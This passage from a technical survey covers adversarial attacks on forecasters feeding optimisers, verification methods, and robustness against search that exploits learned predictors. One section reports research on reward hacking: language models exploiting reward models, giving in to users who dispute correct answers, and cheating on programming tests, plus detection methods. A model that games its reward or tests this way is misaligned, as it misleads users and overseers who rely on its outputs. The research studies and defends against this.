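Gradients can also mislead for an ordinary image classifier, with no optimiser acting on its predictions. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, combines the loss on clean images with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for any difference between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES runs produce networks that look much more robust than they are.

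The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random starts. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that work, without using gradients. AutoAttack combines it with three gradient-based attacks. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
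| Overestimated | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

A developer who tested only on clean images and with PGD would choose the second network, which is about half as accurate as the first under AutoAttack.

The explanation is gradient masking, in which training makes the loss so uneven around each image that its gradient no longer leads to the most damaging change. Li and colleagues counted a network as affected if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With their default settings, 7 of 10 runs were affected. Doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 images reduced the number to zero, as did doubling $\beta$ from 3 to 6. With $\beta$ lowered to 1, all 10 runs were affected at every batch size they tried. Some affected networks recovered later in training, so a check at one stage does not cover versions saved at another.

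The clearest sign that a gradient-based attack has failed is that an attack without gradients does more damage. A random search uses less information about the network, so it should normally do worse. In one unstable run, accuracy on altered training images rose above accuracy on clean ones for a time, which is another sign of a failed search.

Li and colleagues used a further check that measures whether the attack has converged. For an altered input $x^k$, it is

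$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U(x)}\ \big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

One check estimates how much more loss the attack could gain by moving elsewhere within the budget. A sharp rise in this estimate during training coincided with gradient masking. But the check would be falsely reassuring for a linear programme with predicted costs. Where regret is flat, its gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero and the search appears to have finished, even if a larger loss is available elsewhere within the budget.

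These experiments cover only image classification, so they don't show how often a load forecaster would have the same fault. But they do justify including at least one gradient-free attack in the acceptance test. For a forecaster, this could be a random search that alters a few hours of weather data at a time, runs the optimiser and keeps any change that raises the cost.

### Solving for the worst case

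An exact solver removes doubt about whether the search for attacks was good enough. It can produce a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. Xu and colleagues showed how to do this for their whole pipeline by rewriting the network and the optimiser as linear constraints with some variables that must be 0 or 1.

Their network is built from units that output $h=\max(0,a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If $a$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the following constraints describe the unit exactly:

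$$h\ge a,\quad h\ge0,\quad h\le uv,\quad h\le a-l(1-v),\quad v\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $v=1$ forces $h=a$, and setting $v=0$ forces $h=0$.

The optimiser is a quadratic programme, so its best schedule satisfies the KKT conditions. For each limit on a generator or line, these conditions involve the unused capacity $s_j$ and a multiplier $\lambda_j$, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. At the best schedule, at least one of the two is zero, since loosening a limit saves nothing if there is capacity to spare. With a large constant $M$, this becomes

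$$0\le\lambda_j\le M\varphi_j,\qquad 0\le s_j\le M(1-\varphi_j),\qquad \varphi_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

The remaining KKT conditions are already linear. A solver can then search over all permitted inputs for the one that leads to the highest cost.

Xu and colleagues ran this on 15 random samples with budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, using three forecasters, one of them without adversarial training. The exact attacks raised the cost more than 30-step PGD did. Adversarial training still reduced the cost under exact attack, so weak gradients do not fully explain its apparent benefit. However, both budgets were well below the 0.02 and 0.03 used in training, and 15 samples are too few to estimate how often PGD falls far short.

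Xu and colleagues set the constant $M$ to 100,000 from experience. If a true multiplier is larger than $M$, the constraints exclude the corresponding schedule and the solver may miss the worst attack. The researchers fed each attack back through the actual dispatch and redispatch problems and got the same cost. This confirms that the attacks were real, but it does not prove that $M$ was large enough to include every worse attack.

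The method is slow because each unit that might switch and each limit that might bind adds a variable with two possible values. With 100 such variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the worst-case work for exact methods grows exponentially with network size. A larger attack budget makes the problem harder because more units can switch. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact methods as typically limited to moderately sized, already trained networks.

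This formulation also doesn't cover some pipelines. Xu and colleagues could not use it for altered susceptance, because susceptance multiplies a decision variable, which makes the constraints nonlinear. It doesn't cover unit commitment either, because the KKT conditions do not identify the best on-or-off choices.

A developer does not always need the exact answer. Solvers of this kind track the worst attack found so far and a proven limit on how much any attack could cost. If the worst attack found costs €310 and the proven limit has fallen to €390, the predictor already meets a €400 standard and the solver can stop.

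### Faster checks of predictor and optimiser

Faster verification methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. The simplest, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest value of each quantity through the calculation. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $3x$ lies between 0 and 3 and $2x$ between 0 and 2, so the method places $3x-2x$ between −2 and 3. The true range is 0 to 1, but the method does not account for both terms containing the same $x$. CROWN, a more refined method, uses linear bounds to track such relationships and usually gives a narrower range.

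*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applied the simple method to grid dispatch by replacing most hard constraints with penalties. The program runs on graphics processors and handles a grid with 8,316 nodes and thousands of possible line failures. On small cases, the mean gap between the bounds and the best solution was below 3.98 per cent. But the paper bounded the best achievable market surplus and did not include a learned forecaster. To bound the harm of a wrong forecast, the calculation would have to follow the schedule the optimiser chooses, because a range covering every permitted schedule would include many that the optimiser would never pick.

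For a linear programme with predicted costs, a developer can avoid this problem by checking the optimiser's choice through the predictor alone. The decision $z^*$ stays the same if, for every neighbouring corner $v$,

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal U(x)}\ \hat c(x+\delta)^\top(v-z^*)>0.$$

This is the certified counterpart of the attack on cost differences. Existing network verifiers can bound the left-hand side because it is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Bounding the difference directly works better than bounding each predicted cost separately. If false weather can only move all 24 electricity prices up or down together by €3, the ranking never changes, but separate bounds suggest that it might. This approach is an inference from how the verifiers work. It can certify that the decision stays the same, but not how much a changed decision would cost.

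Birbil and Chi come closest to a fast check of the predictor and optimiser together, but they consider random error rather than an attack. They assume a linear predictor whose output enters the constraints of a linear programme. Near a given input, the decision changes in proportion to any change in the input, so one run of the optimiser is enough to calculate the chance of breaking a limit.

Their example has five generators and a forecast demand of 500 megawatts. The two cheapest run at full capacity and a third supplies the remaining 120 megawatts. Emissions are 409 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 19.5 tonnes below the cap. The forecast depends on a load index and a renewable-energy index. Emissions rise by 66 tonnes per unit of the load index and fall by 22 tonnes per unit of the renewable-energy index. Given the assumed errors in the two indices, emissions have a standard deviation of about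 9.8 tonnes. The cap is therefore two standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.3 per cent.

The same numbers give a certificate against an attacker who can change each index by up to $\varepsilon$. Such an attacker can raise emissions by at most $(66+22)\varepsilon$, so emissions stay below the cap as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than 19.5/88, or about 0.22. This limit is only about one and a half standard deviations of the ordinary error in each index. A low failure rate under random error is weak evidence of safety under attack, because random errors break the cap in about one in 44 cases, while an attacker allowed slightly more than 0.22 could break it every time.

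The method becomes inaccurate if the third generator reaches zero or full output before emissions reach the cap, because a different generator then responds to demand. It also fails for neural networks and for predicted costs. Birbil and Chi leave nonlinear predictors to future work, so testing a forecaster like the one in *E2E-AT* still requires the slower exact method.

Certified limits can also be too cautious to guide a decision. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) discusses networks that replace the optimiser. Their average error can be below 1 per cent while their worst-case error exceeds 100 per cent, and the paper argues that screening them by the worst case is computationally demanding and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. That objection is reasonable when inputs vary by chance, but weaker when an attacker can seek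 out and supply the worst input.

### Guarantees from the training data

For some simpler predictors, the training data can provide a statistical guarantee without a separate test set. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of support vector regression that predicts a band instead of a single value. Training makes the band as narrow as it can while penalising examples that fall outside it. To make the predictor more robust, the developer adds several altered copies of each example and requires the band to cover them too.

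The guarantee concerns the chance that an attack could push a new example outside the band. To calculate it, the developer counts the training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

- some attack within the assumed limits can push the example outside the band;
- the example, or one of its altered copies used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the band.

Examples on the edge helped to determine where the band lies, so counting them corrects for overfitting. If the count is $s$ out of $N$ examples, Campi and colleagues prove that, at a confidence level the developer chooses in advance, the true risk lies between two bounds that both approach $s/N$ as $N$ grows. The result covers every attack within the assumed limits, even though training used only a few altered copies.

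The theorem requires independent examples from the same source as future data, and outcomes that vary continuously for any given input. The developer does not need to know how the data are distributed. The theorem also applies to other methods that choose a model or a decision by convex optimisation with penalties for violations, but not to ordinary neural-network training, which is not convex.

Campi and colleagues tested the bounds on data from a remotely piloted model aircraft that NASA flew into stalls. They trained two predictors of lift on 1,350 points drawn at random from 12 flights. The assumed attacks represented differences between flights rather than deliberate tampering.

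| Training | Examples counted | Risk under attack, with 99.99% confidence | Rough estimate from four other flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 108 | 4.8 to 12.0% | 7.6% |
| With altered copies | 14 | 0.2 to 2.9% | 1.4% |

The robust predictor's band was 18 per cent wider, but its upper limit on risk was a quarter as high. Both estimates fall within the proven ranges, but they are weak confirmation because Campi and colleagues obtained them by multiplying the observed share of errors by four, to stand in for an attacker who has several ways to alter each point.

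The developer can use the same calculation to see how risk grows with the strength of the attack, by keeping the trained predictor fixed, enlarging the assumed attacks and counting again. A jump in the upper limit would reveal a weakness just beyond the expected budget, much as the test at 0.05 did in the first example.

A band that covers the true value does not by itself limit regret. A grid operator could use the band to limit regret by keeping enough generation available to meet any demand within it. A wrong forecast would then cause load shedding only if demand rose above the band, so the upper limit on risk would also limit how often that happens. The operator would still have to check that the generators can raise their output quickly enough, and that the training hours are far enough apart to count as independent.

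## When the optimiser itself seeks out the errors

Guarantees against an outside attacker cover inputs close to real ones, so they offer little protection when the optimiser can choose the predictor's input. An engineer might use a program to search for the wing shape that a neural network rates highest, or a developer might train a language model to write text that maximises a learned score. The search then drifts towards inputs that the predictor overrates, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

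### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Suppose an engineer is choosing among 100 turbine blades, each of which would produce 50 kilowatts. A predictor estimates each blade's output with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 kilowatts. The engineer picks the blade with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 55 kilowatts, which is 5 more than the blade produces.

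| Blades compared | Average estimate for the chosen blade | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7 kW | 1.7 kW |
| 100 | 55.0 kW | 5.0 kW |
| 10,000 | 57.7 kW | 7.7 kW |

Although the predictor is unbiased, choosing the highest score also selects for large positive errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis. The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations.

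The engineer in this example is disappointed, but regret is zero because all the blades are equally good. The selection effect causes regret when the predictor is less accurate for some options than for others. Suppose 100 conventional blades each produce 50 kilowatts and the predictor's errors for them have a standard deviation of 1, while 100 unusual blades each produce only 47 and the errors have a standard deviation of 4. The highest estimate averages 52.5 among the conventional blades and 57 among the unusual ones, so the engineer will nearly always pick an unusual blade and lose 3 kilowatts.

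### Search length in place of epsilon

Epsilon is a distance from a true input, and a design search has no true input to measure from. The optimiser simply looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X} f_\theta(x),$$

where $\mathcal X$ contains every design it may consider. The threat therefore depends on how large $\mathcal X$ is and how thoroughly the optimiser searches it, which the developer can measure by the number of candidates or gradient steps.

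Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved how the overestimate grows with the number of candidates $N$. If errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate for the chosen candidate is at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

They also showed that it can grow at this rate. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the limit by only 41 per cent, so a longer search does limited extra harm if the errors stay the same size. The greater danger is that a longer search reaches inputs unlike the training data, where the errors are larger.

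*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) documents this in language models. Developers often train a language model to write responses that score highly on a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised responses to score highly on them. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score, their measure of true quality, rose and then fell.

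They measured the search by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original language model. The simplest search generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, for which

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

True quality, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

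The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to zero when $d$ doubles from there. For example, a gain that peaks at 20 responses disappears at about 9,700. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Halving $\beta$ in this example would move the peak to about 9,700 responses and double the maximum gain.

Random errors alone do not explain the fall in true quality. If true quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though expected quality rises by less than the score does. A fall requires a worse kind of error, such as when a reward model has learned to reward longer answers and keeps doing so when the answers are already too long.

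KL is a reliable way to compare search length only between runs of the same method. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model in small steps to raise the score, reached a far higher KL than picking the best of $n$ for the same improvement. Developers often add a penalty on KL to limit the search. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

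How much search is worthwhile also depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the true gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-$n$ search, KL is close to $\ln n-1$, so we can infer from the formula that ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many candidates.

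Aouad and colleagues raised the amount of data, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best gain closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in one set of runs. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact curve is uncertain. With either curve, a developer needs many times more data to make a much longer search worthwhile.

### Training a predictor to distrust unfamiliar designs

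Ordinary adversarial training requires the right answer for each altered input. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody knows how well an untested design would work. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their method starts from a fixed set of past designs with measured values and lowers the scores of the designs that a search finds.

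1. Take designs from the data and improve each one's predicted value by 50 steps of gradient ascent, $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\nabla_x f_\theta(x_t)$.
2. Update the predictor to fit the measured values, while lowering its predictions for the designs found in step 1 and raising them for the designs in the data.
3. Repeat both steps throughout training, because each update changes which designs the predictor overrates.
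4. When training ends, start from the best design in the data and run 50 steps of the same search to get the final design.

If $\mathcal D$ is the data and $\mu$ the set of designs found by the search, the loss in step 2 is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{\mu}[f_\theta(x)]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[f_\theta(x)]\Big).$$

The last term stops the penalty from dragging down every prediction, including those for known designs.

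The best penalty weight $\alpha$ differs between tasks, so instead of fixing it, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit $\tau$ on the gap between the two average predictions. Training raises $\alpha$ while the gap exceeds $\tau$ and lowers it when the gap is smaller. They set $\tau$ to 0.5 standard deviations of the known values for designs described by continuous numbers, and to 2 standard deviations for discrete designs such as DNA sequences.

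This gap is only a stand-in for the overestimate, which the developer cannot measure without building the new designs. Suppose the predictions correctly average zero for known designs and average 0.5 for new ones. The predictor underrates the new designs by 0.5 if their true average is 1, but overrates them by 1.5 if it is −1. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so both meet the limit of 0.5.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the average prediction for the searched designs at or below their average true value. The proof relies on assumptions about the network and the smoothness of the true values, and it does not cover every individual design. It also applies only to searches like those used in training, which is why the method uses 50 steps in both training and the final search, and the number and size of these steps take the place of epsilon.

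### What the penalty gains and costs

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including designing robots, proteins and superconducting materials. Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Best of 128 designs | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor | 0.750 | 0.464 |
| Gradient ascent on the average of several predictors | 0.852 | 0.528 |
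| Model inversion, which generates designs for a target value | 0.745 | 0.574 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 | 0.590 |

The conservative model was the only method that found a design better than the best one in the data on every task. On one robot task, gradient ascent on an ordinary predictor reached only 0.293, although the data already contained a design that scored 0.565.

The median matters more to an engineer who can build only one design. In a task of choosing a robot controller's weights, the conservative model's median design scored 0.375, while the best controller in the data scored 1.

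The penalty can also make results worse when an ordinary predictor is already reliable. For superconductors, the median design scored 0.386 with the conservative model and 0.476 with plain gradient ascent. This resembles the loss of performance on clean data from adversarial training.

If $\alpha$ is too large, the predictor gives low scores to everything outside the data, and the optimiser cannot move away from designs that already exist. If it is too small, the search can still find overrated designs. The effect of $\tau$ is less clear. Trabucco and colleagues found more stable results with larger values in the range they tested, even though a larger limit permits a larger gap and so might be expected to make results less stable. A developer should try several values, which requires building and measuring at least a few designs.

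The conservative model's clearest benefit was that the length of the search mattered less. True performance stayed high for longer than with an ordinary predictor, where it was good at a carefully chosen number of steps but soon fell if the search continued. An engineer without new measurements can't tell when to stop, so this stability may be more useful than a higher peak.

Researchers have since developed many alternatives. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still uses conservative models as a baseline, and *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists conservative penalties alongside methods that generate promising designs directly. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes a recent argument that predictors should learn to rank designs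 rather than estimate their values. Ma and Zhao supported this argument by proving that the candidate a predictor scores highest is always within $\epsilon$ of the best available if and only if the predictor never ranks two candidates in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than $\epsilon$.

Limiting the search directly may be simpler. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures each wing's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours in the training data and stops the optimiser from choosing wings beyond a set distance. This restores a limit similar to epsilon, but measured from the whole set of known designs instead of from one true input.

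### Finding the responses that a reward model overrates

A language model under training can exploit a reward model in the same way, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) look for overrated responses before this happens. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to help recognise these responses.

1. Train a separate language model to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores very low. It maximises $R_1-\lambda R_2$, with $\lambda$ usually above 1, provided that $R_1$ is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.
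2. Keep only responses for which this difference is unusually large, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary response that scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model in the same way and repeat.

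For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_\ell$, the reward model's training loss is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_w)-R(y_\ell))}}.$$

If an ordinary response scores 1 and an overrated one scores 3, the loss is 2.13. If training changes the scores to 2 and −1, the loss falls to 0.05. As with conservative models, the developer does not need to know the bad response's exact value, only that it should score lower than the ordinary one.

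The attacks exposed crude mistakes in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79 to 100 per cent of the attacks on each model.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained language models against the new reward models. Quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In their synthetic test, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training could safely run for longer. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

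### How much a reward model needs

About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best results, and adding more made the final language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds of adversarial training were enough, since a third brought little gain and their attack no longer worked.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) varied the strength of training more directly. They trained reward models on typing errors, swapped words, inserted sentences and small changes to the numerical representation of words. Medium strength was the setting that gave the lowest loss on unaltered text, and high strength was at least double the medium setting. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model. An AI judge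 preferred the results from both strengths to those from an ordinarily trained reward model, by about 46 to 43 per cent in one set of runs, with the rest ties. The judge's preferences showed no significant difference between medium and high, but high strength made the reward model less accurate on unaltered text than one with no adversarial training, so medium is the better choice.

Medium training protected better against some attacks than others. The share of rejected responses that an attacker could push above the preferred one fell from 93 to 63 per cent with typing errors, but only from 99 to 97 per cent when a language model suggested plausible replacement words. These attacks allowed up to 512 rounds of edits. Tamber and colleagues found that shorter attacks made the reward models look more robust than they were.

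Adv-RM can miss errors that both of its reward models share. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares Adv-RM with a method that keeps checking for exploitation while the language model trains. This method first trains one model to exploit the reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal signals. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. The table gives results for one language model, in per cent.

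| Training | Gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer | Cheats on programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 40.6 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the auditor's examples | 43.1 | 32.3 |
| Auditor active during training | 36.4 | 18.4 |

Adv-RM removed much of the damage, but cheating remained far more common than before reinforcement learning. The same examples helped more when an auditor used them during training than when they were only used to build a new reward model.

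Developers can also replace the reward model as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a reinforcement-learning search of total length $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise true quality by $\beta d\ln k$. This assumes that every new reward model is equally robust and that distances add across rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) similarly uses the language model's internal states to keep the reward model up to date. It describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, a flaw that a language model could keep exploiting if the reward model never changed.

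The problem remains widespread. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacking responses and found severe failures on some types of hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both improving the reward and limiting the search, because a short search does not fix an unreliable reward, and even a better one can fail if the search is very long.

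### Checking what the search selects

Testing a predictor on random inputs can miss the errors an optimiser would find. Suppose the predictor badly overrates one design in 1,000. A test of 300 random designs has a 74 per cent chance of including none of the overrated ones. But a search through 1,000 designs has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and will probably choose it if the predictor inflates its score enough.

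Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the search on fresh sets of candidates and measuring only the winner each time. If 59 independent searches produce no unacceptable winner, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such searches would produce one. Ma and Zhao proved that no other kind of test can give this assurance with substantially fewer measurements. In their experiments on three design tasks, the results of 120-round tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the predictor's performance in actual searches, while the correlation for $R^2$, the usual measure of predictive accuracy, was as low as 0.33.

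The test searches have to be as long and as unconstrained as the real one. A predictor that passes a search of 1,000 candidates may fail a search of a million, and passing for one kind of design does not guarantee passing for another.

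## When more adversarial training does not help

Training against stronger attacks stops helping a predictor pass its acceptance test once the remaining harm comes from something that training cannot change.

### Signs that it is time to stop

One sign that more adversarial training no longer helps is that the cost under attack levels off while the clean cost keeps rising. In the weather attacks on the 14-node grid, light adversarial training saved about 270 units of cost under attack for every unit it added to the clean cost. Going from light to medium training saved fewer than 3 units per added unit of clean cost, and going from medium to strong saved about 2, although attacks were still very costly.

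Training also cannot help if the attack budget is as large as the differences the predictor has to detect. Take two past days whose temperatures differ by no more than $2\varepsilon$ and whose other inputs match. An attacker can move both days' readings to the same midpoint, so any predictor gives the same forecast for both, and the optimiser makes the same decision $z$. If the true values are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the regret on the worse of the two days is at least

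$$\min_z\ \max_{i=1,2}\ \big[c(z,y_i)-c(z^*(y_i),y_i)\big].$$

For example, suppose demand is 100 megawatts on a day at 74°F and 140 megawatts on a day at 77°F. An attacker who can alter the reading by 2°F can produce the same reading on both days, so the optimiser must use one schedule for both. If each megawatt of shortfall costs €1,900 and each surplus megawatt costs €100, the best such schedule is 138 megawatts. Its regret is €3,800 on either day, so no amount of training can meet a limit of €400.

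This limit follows from the definition of the budget, and a developer can look for such pairs in past data before training. Exact matches will be rare, so the result is usually an estimate. Some pairs will also differ in demand because of factors missing from the inputs, and these pairs cause regret even without an attack.

The fault may also lie outside the predictor, for example in falsified line limits. To check this, the developer can replace the attacked prediction with the true value and run the optimiser again. If the decision is still costly, a better predictor would not have prevented it.

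Systems that replace the optimiser with a neural network have a similar problem. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) tested three such networks for power grids after an attacker had corrupted their data. Two produced schedules that broke the grid's constraints. The third has the constraints built into its structure and never broke them, but the gap between its cost and the lowest possible cost tripled.

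### Inputs that leave the optimiser without an answer

An altered input can also stop the optimiser from producing any decision. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues showed this in *Beyond NaN* (2023) for systems in which a neural network supplies some of the coefficients in the optimiser's constraints. NaN, short for "not a number", is what a computer returns when a calculation has no defined result.

Suppose two generators have to supply 100 megawatts, and a contract fixes their total fuel use at 100.3 units. The first burns 1 unit per megawatt, and the network estimates that the second burns 1.01. The schedule has to satisfy

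$$z_1+z_2=100,\qquad z_1+1.01\,z_2=100.3,$$

so the first generator supplies 70 megawatts and the second 30. If an attacker lowers the estimate to 1.001, the only solution is −200 and 300 megawatts. At exactly 1, the two equations contradict each other and there is no solution. The matrix of coefficients is then singular, which means that its rows no longer carry independent information.

Wong and colleagues searched for inputs that make this matrix singular. They tested their searches on an assignment problem, a type of Sudoku puzzle read from an image, and a simulated car that reads a traffic sign and plans its speed. The most effective search succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of trials, even when it could alter only the image of the traffic sign. Two searches with a stronger theoretical basis often failed, partly because rounding errors kept the matrix from becoming exactly singular. A developer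 who tried only those two could wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

Adversarial training may make singular matrices rarer, but it does not rule them out. It covers inputs close to the training data, whereas Wong and colleagues let the attacker send any valid image. It also needs a loss to minimise, and there is none when a singular matrix leaves the decision undefined. Wong and colleagues note that such inputs can make training itself fail abruptly. A low decision cost also does not show that the matrix is far from singular.

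The attack does not work if the constraints are fixed. In ordinary Sudoku, for instance, the rules are the same for every puzzle, so an altered image cannot make the matrix singular. The simplest defence is therefore to keep the predictor's output out of the constraint coefficients where the application allows it.

### Repairing the optimisation problem

The repair that Wong and colleagues propose sits between the predictor and the solver. It breaks the matrix down into its singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number, and it is infinite for a singular matrix. The repair raises any value that is too small:

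$$\sigma_i'=\max\big(\sigma_i,\ \sigma_{\max}/B\big).$$

The repair keeps the condition number at or below a chosen bound $B$ for any input. None of the attacks succeeded with bounds of 2, 10, 100 and 200. The repair less than doubled the computing time.

An answer always exists after the repair, but it may not be good. The fuel example shows that $B$ is hard to choose. The uncorrupted matrix has a condition number of about 402, and the attack lowers the fuel estimate to exactly 1.

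| Bound $B$ | Schedule without an attack | Schedule under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 and 45 MW | 43 and 58 MW, or the reverse |
| 1,000 | 70 and 30 MW | −25 and 125 MW, or the reverse |

The lower of the two bounds distorts the schedule computed from uncorrupted predictions, while the higher one does not change that schedule but allows an attack to produce a meaningless one. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error in the solution is at most the original condition number divided by $B$. They suggest passing this error limit to the next system so that it can accept or reject the solution.

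The best bound varied between tasks. For the car, a bound of 2 gave by far the lowest loss on ordinary test data, partly because the undefended system sometimes failed without any attack. In one version of the assignment problem, bounds of 2, 10 and 100 increased the loss, and only a bound of 200 reduced it.

Constraints can also conflict without a singular matrix, for example when the optimiser has to schedule at least 120 megawatts from generators that can supply only 100. *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning* (Bambade, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) handles this by replacing the constraints $Cz\le u$ with $Cz\le u+s$, where $s$ is the smallest shift in the limits for which a solution exists.

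In this example, it relaxes both limits by 10 megawatts and schedules 110 megawatts, which is 10 more than the generators can produce. The schedule is therefore useful for training but not as an instruction to the grid. An operator could instead use the size of the shift in the limits as an alarm, since it is zero whenever the original problem has a solution.

A plan can also satisfy the predicted constraints but be impossible to carry out. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) gives the example of a delivery company that underestimates its customers' demand and plans routes its vehicles cannot complete. Training can help here because the solver works normally and the prediction is wrong. The paper's method trains the predictor to make such plans less likely.

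### Planning for a range of predictions

Other protections work alongside adversarial training. Each relies on a different assumption, and most cost something even when nobody attacks.

| Protection | What has to be true | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that plans for a range of predictions | The prediction error stays within the range | More cautious decisions every day |
| Input check | The attacker cannot also alter the reference | A second data source and false alarms |
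| Safe default decision | The default is safe in every situation that triggers it | Worse decisions after false alarms |
| Referral to a person or second model | The reviewer does better, and the attacker cannot control what gets referred | Delay and the reviewer's time |
| Physical slack | Spare equipment responds in time | Buying and maintaining the equipment |

Caunhye and colleagues' optimiser plans for the worst case over a range, an approach called robust optimisation. Its guarantee holds only if the true value is inside the range. Widening the range makes this more likely but can leave the forecast with no influence. In the hub example of Kurtz and van Parys, a wide enough range always puts the hub at the centre of the region, wherever the forecast places the customers.

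Kurtz and van Parys propose a method, GARO, for planners who don't know how large the error will be. For each possible error size $\gamma$, it compares a decision's worst-case cost with the lowest that any decision could achieve at that size. In its simplest form, it then picks the decision whose largest such difference is smallest.

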